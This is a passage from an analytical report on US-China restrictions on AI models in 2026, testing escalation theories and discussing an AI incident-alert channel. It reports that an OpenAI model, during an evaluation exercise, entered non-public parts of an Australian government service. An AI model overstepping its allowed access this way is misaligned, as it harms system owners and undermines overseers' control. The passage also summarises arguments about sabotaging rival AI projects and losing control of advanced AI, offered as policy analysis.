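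Chinese officials openly described only the June and August 2026 measures as responses, and neither responded to a restriction on AI models. The orders against Anthropic and DeepSeek and China's draft controls dealt directly with models, and none led to a known countermeasure.

The short gaps elsewhere in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose China announces ten significant trade measures a year, at times that have nothing to do with American policy. The chance that at least one of them falls within *d* days after a given American measure is

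1 − e<sup>−10d/365</sup>,

which is about 24% for ten days and 32% for two weeks. The 14-day gap in the TikTok case could therefore easily be a coincidence. The August package is different because MOFCOM named the American agencies it was answering.

The argument that AI restrictions are pushing the two countries towards conflict has four premises:

1. A capability jump leads a government to restrict models.
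2. The other government reads the restriction as hostile.
3. Its replies grow stronger or spread to other fields.
4. This growth raises the risk of armed conflict.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A restriction with purely domestic causes could still start a hostile exchange, but the release of a new model would then be a poor warning sign. Two countries can also impose trade restrictions on each other for years without coming closer to war.

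### Did capability jumps cause the restrictions?

China published its draft on 16 October, and the American order against DeepSeek became public three days later. DHS had signed the order 12 weeks before the draft came out, so the draft's publication could not have prompted it. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reports the delay. Officials could still have chosen the order's publication date with China in mind, since a finished notice takes little time to file, but only the timing suggests that they did.

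China's draft is just as unlikely to have been a reply to the DeepSeek order. The American law behind the order entitles a company to notice of a recommendation against it and 30 days to respond. DeepSeek may therefore have known by early summer what was coming and could have told Beijing. But Chinese officials were already working on the draft in the first half of the year, and its new controls on solar power and biomedicine would be an odd response to a ban on one company's models.

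Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, too late to explain either measure. Chinese officials had already started on their draft, and DHS signed its order only eight days after the release. Bot Mutiny reports that the order followed a review of a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. If DeepSeek had its full 30 days to respond, the council must have made that recommendation by late June.

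R1 is a better example of a capability jump that led to restrictions, because three American states restricted DeepSeek within a month of the model's release. The link was still indirect. The governors worried mostly about data, and R1's quality mattered because it made the app popular enough to reach government phones.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, is the most likely to have influenced both governments. The June order to Anthropic covered its successors, and Chinese fears about what it could do probably shaped the entries on cyber tools in the October draft. It may not have prompted the draft as a whole, because Yuyuan Tantian dates the start of the work to "the first half of 2026", which includes the three months before Mythos Preview appeared.

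A jump in capability can cause alarm without leading to new rules. K3 revived several American proposals to limit private use of Chinese models, but none had been adopted by November.

Other causes explain much of the rest. Several of the rules took years to prepare, including the 2020 export list, on which China began consulting in 2018. The solar entries in China's draft are consistent with commercial protection, which may also explain some American support for a ban, since Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from the loss of cheap competitors. Domestic politics affected the timing of the chip rule, which followed a scandal at Nvidia. New models seem mainly to have revived or sped up restrictions that officials already wanted.

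### How each government reads the other's measures

Beijing publicly treated the DeepSeek order as hostile. MOFCOM accused Washington of using national security "as a cover for suppression and containment", according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The order dated from late July, as an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) correctly stated. But Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), published the same day, reported that the American government had ordered its agencies to stop using the tools "on Monday", meaning 19 October. Chinese readers who relied on Xinhua's account could easily have thought that the order came three days after China published its draft.

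MOFCOM's angry wording is weak evidence of escalation, however, because the ministry uses similar words about most American restrictions. In the same statement, it asked Washington to "make good use" of the two countries' new dialogue on AI. The request suggests that Chinese officials had not given up on cooperation, though they may have made it only to look reasonable.

Political scientists have long studied how governments misread each other in this way. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American scholar Robert Jervis described two models of how hostility grows. In one, the deterrence model, a state wants to expand and its leaders look for weakness in others. Concessions encourage them, so their opponents should stand firm.

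In Jervis's spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each takes precautions that alarm the other. Leaders know that their own precautions are defensive and assume that the rival's leaders know it too. When the rival reacts, they take the reaction as proof of aggression and add more precautions. Firmness then makes the conflict worse, and reassurance can ease it. Jervis did not think either model was always right. Which one applies depends on what the rival's leaders want, and the same behaviour often fits both models.

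Applied to AI, the deterrence model predicts that Beijing would exploit American restraint and back down when Washington acted firmly. The spiral model predicts that American restrictions would lead China to tighten its own, while restraint by either country would encourage restraint by the other.

Commerce added no companies to the Entity List for about a year from October 2025, which allows a partial test of the spiral model. During that pause Beijing kept its October 2025 rare-earth controls suspended, as the model predicts, although it had also agreed to do so in the truce. In the same period it undid the Manus sale and drafted its AI controls. A supporter of deterrence could say Beijing was exploiting American restraint, but both measures concerned technology that Beijing regarded as China's own, and neither took away anything Washington had been relying on.

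China's replies in June and August 2026 fit the spiral model, since each followed new American measures and added new Chinese ones. Beijing's conduct after the November chip rule fits deterrence better. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium exports to the United States. Beijing may still reply, however. The rule was less than three weeks old in early December, and Beijing took more than seven months to answer the American decision on foreign drones.

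The Busan truce fits both the deterrence model and the spiral model. Trump's tariff threat may have made Beijing suspend its October controls, as deterrence would predict. But Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return, and the dispute ended only when both governments made concessions, which fits the spiral model.

Jervis refined the theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), arguing that spirals are less likely when outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A ban on DeepSeek in American agencies looks fairly defensive, because it protects those agencies' data and leaves DeepSeek free to improve its models. The chip rule makes it harder for every large Chinese developer to train its next model, so Chinese officials have more reason to see it as an attack. MOFCOM's threat over the chip rule was firmer than its threat over the DeepSeek order, which fits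 his argument, but the chip rule also does far more economic damage, which could explain the difference just as well.

Models that are good at finding software flaws are the hardest to classify as offensive or defensive, because they are useful for both. When Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected defenders and left China out, it could honestly describe the programme as defensive, while Zhou Hongyi of 360 could just as honestly see a rival with a new way into Chinese systems. Unlike a use restriction at home, an export restriction on such a model creates this ambiguity, because it lets the home country keep a possible weapon for itself.

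### Do the replies grow or spread?

Most of China's material replies in the table fell outside AI. The American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer an explanation in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks for payments, data or components often run through a few central hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government also needs laws and agencies capable of using that power, so having an important company on its territory is not enough.

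Both the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect appear in the AI cases. The American fear that Beijing could read prompts on DeepSeek's servers concerns the panopticon effect. Washington used a chokepoint when it made Anthropic cut off foreigners, and the remote-access rule uses another. Downloaded weights offer neither advantage, so China's draft makes more sense as an attempt to create the legal powers for a future chokepoint than as the use of an existing one.

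Under Farrell and Newman's theory, a government will reply where it controls a hub, whatever the field of the original dispute. Beijing controls an important hub in rare earths and none yet in AI models, so one would expect it to answer restrictions on AI models with controls on rare earths. The theory is less helpful in predicting whether replies will grow. Governments with strong chokepoints may use them, or each may hold back for fear that the other will. China and the United States did both in October 2025. Repeated use also weakens a chokepoint, as it did with rare earths after 2010.

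Beijing's replies in 2026 were stronger in the summer than in the autumn. It put controls on ten companies in June and announced five broader measures in August, but in October it answered the DeepSeek order with protests, and in November it answered the chip rule with an unspecified threat. The autumn of 2025 looks much more like escalation because each round of measures was broader than the last, but the dispute stopped growing within three weeks.

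The growth in restrictions is clearer when each country is considered separately. American limits on DeepSeek began with state government devices in early 2025, reached the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon that December, and extended to civilian agencies in July 2026. In November the House chairmen proposed extending the limits to all Chinese models in federal systems. China's export list had a handful of AI entries in 2020, and the 2026 draft would add 23 technologies. The official reasons for these steps were mostly about the technology or the companies, so each government may have become stricter without responding much to the other. Each can still use the other's plans to justify its own rules, as the House chairmen did when they cited possible Chinese export limits.

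The measures that both governments have prepared but not used could also make a future exchange faster. Commerce could publish the Entity List additions that Stan described without restarting the review, and Beijing could let the suspension of its rare-earth controls lapse. Holding these measures back has avoided a confrontation so far, but both governments could still respond strongly within days.

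### From lost trade to war

Most trade disputes end without violence, so a report on growing restrictions needs to explain how they could lead to armed conflict. The American political scientist Dale Copeland offers an explanation in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberal scholars usually argue that trade makes war less likely because both countries would lose by fighting. Many realists argue the opposite, because dependence on a rival makes a country vulnerable and gives its leaders a reason to seize what they need. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what leaders expect of future trade.

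A simple version of his argument is

E = pB − (1 − p)C,

where E is the expected value of relying on trade, p is the leaders' estimate of the chance that trade will continue, B is the benefit if it does and C is the cost of being cut off. If E falls far enough, leaders may come to prefer war, even when current trade is still profitable.

E reaches zero when p equals C/(B + C), so the more a country would lose from being cut off, the higher the chance of continued supply must be to keep E positive. Suppose a country gains 10 from buying a commodity and would lose 100 without it. E turns negative once its leaders think the chance of continued supply is below 91%. If the country could replace the commodity easily and would lose only 5, E would turn negative only below 33%. Small doubts are therefore dangerous only when a country depends heavily on something it cannot replace.

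Copeland's best-known example is Japan in 1941, which bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets. Japanese buyers needed permission to use their dollars, and American officials did not give it. By August the freeze had become a complete oil embargo. Japan had stocks for two years at most, and its leaders saw a choice between giving up their conquests and seizing the oil of the Dutch East Indies before their own ran out. On 7 December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

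Roosevelt probably did not intend a total embargo. The historian Irvine Anderson, in a 1975 article, called it a "bureaucratic reflex", because the officials who handled the licences turned a flexible policy into a rigid one. The same could happen with the November chip rule, which provides for case-by-case review. If licensing officials refuse nearly every application, Chinese leaders will regard the rule as a ban, whatever the White House intended.

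Critics object that the embargo was as much a result of Japanese aggression as a cause of it. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States froze Japanese assets in response to a further advance. Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), blames Japanese domestic politics, in which the army and navy supported each other's plans for expansion and nobody had the power to limit the total. Copeland answers that leaders from rival factions feared losing markets and raw materials long before the embargo. The case only partly supports his theory, because a government less committed to conquest might have accepted American terms.

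Restrictions on AI models are very different from the oil embargo, because each country could replace whatever it gets from the other's models. In Copeland's terms, both countries would lose little from being cut off, and even a complete break would barely change the expected value of trade.

Advanced chips are closer to oil, but Japan's navy could not have sailed without oil, while a shortage of rented chips would delay Kimi K4 by perhaps half a year. A stronger version of the argument concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A war over the island would probably stop that production, and the fewer of those chips China can buy, the less it would lose. This is a real drawback of chip controls, but Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, and Chinese industry still buys many less advanced chips there.

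In Copeland's theory, expectations about future trade are the more worrying factor. In November the two governments extended their truce by only two months, so businesses and officials on both sides have little reason to count on stable trade and have begun to look for other suppliers. As they find them, each country will lose less from a break in trade, which makes a break more likely but less dangerous.

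### Sabotage of AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a more direct route to conflict. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten every other state, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project.

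Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back because it would know that a bid for dominance invited sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this escalation from leading to war, they recommend that states make clear in advance what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

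Export restrictions could make such sabotage either more or less likely. The chip rule widens the gap between American and Chinese developers, so it could make Beijing fear American dominance sooner. But Washington has less reason to sabotage a Chinese project that is well behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang support strict controls on chips and better protection of model weights, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

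Several scholars responded to the paper in 2025. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubted that governments would recognise the moment to act or that sabotage would reliably stop a project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear analogy. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while this scheme would have states attack a rival that had not yet used force. Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies might miss a breakthrough that came from better methods instead of bigger data centres. R1, for example, surprised American officials who had been watching China's supply of chips. Spies could also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and provoke needless sabotage.

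The objections weaken the claim that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. They are weaker evidence that nobody would try sabotage, since a government can misjudge its chances and act anyway. But none of the measures in the table is an act of sabotage, and Chinese models trailed the best American ones in 2026. For now, the argument describes a danger that would arise if one country came close to a decisive lead, and it gives little reason to think that a procurement ban or an export licence would start a conflict.

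Simulation exercises can roughly test such arguments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years. The facilitators found that races between the players were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, and that cybersecurity was crucial. These results fit the spiral model. But the game covers the whole competition over AI, so the results do not show what a restriction on models adds to it. A direct test would introduce a measure like China's draft to some groups but not to otherwise identical ones, then compare how far each group escalated. Even that test would be limited, because the players would know they could not lose a real war or election.

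### Restraint and the September 2026 agreement

Some of the restraint in these cases had little to do with the other government. Commerce lifted its order to Anthropic after the company accepted conditions, without asking anything of China. The automatic licences in China's draft seem meant to address Chinese companies' concerns. They also make the draft less threatening to foreigners who use open-weight models, but that may be a side effect.

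The pause in adding companies to the Entity List is better evidence that fear of retaliation can hold a government back, because Reuters' sources gave that fear as the reason for the pause. The Busan truce is the clearest case of each government holding back in return for the other doing the same. Neither dealt with AI models themselves, although the pause kept DeepSeek off the list.

The two governments also agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the governments explored a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue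 on the technology's risks and benefits.

The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's version uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both sides agreed to use it. The version from China's State Council, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference would matter if one government thought the channel covered only the most advanced models and the other expected a warning about any serious failure.

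Bessent explained the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to share ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them. China's public summary of the agreement does not mention these subjects. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

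EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what either government had to do after an alert. The governments had also not announced a date for the exchange due that month. In his speech a week earlier, on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, so it was probably not ready for use when the DeepSeek order became public in October.

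An accident in June 2026 shows why those rules matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might well have suspected espionage. A quick warning could help, but only if American officials thought the accident was serious enough to report and Chinese officials believed them.

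Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, made a similar point, citing Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. But he warned that without shared criteria, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation could begin by sharing limited technical information that revealed no sensitive details.

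The channel could therefore reduce the risk that an AI accident leads to a military crisis, which is a different danger from an escalating trade dispute. At the same summit, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They had agreed earlier to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control, as AsiaOne notes. These steps affect the risk of war more directly than any of the rules on models do.

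None of the published terms requires either government to warn the other before it restricts a model, a chip or a company. MOFCOM invoked the dialogue in its complaint about the DeepSeek order, so it evidently hoped the dialogue would cover such disputes. Bessent's agenda covers testing, human control and incident alerts, but not these disputes. Washington issued the chip rule four weeks after MOFCOM's request and six days after Bessent's speech.
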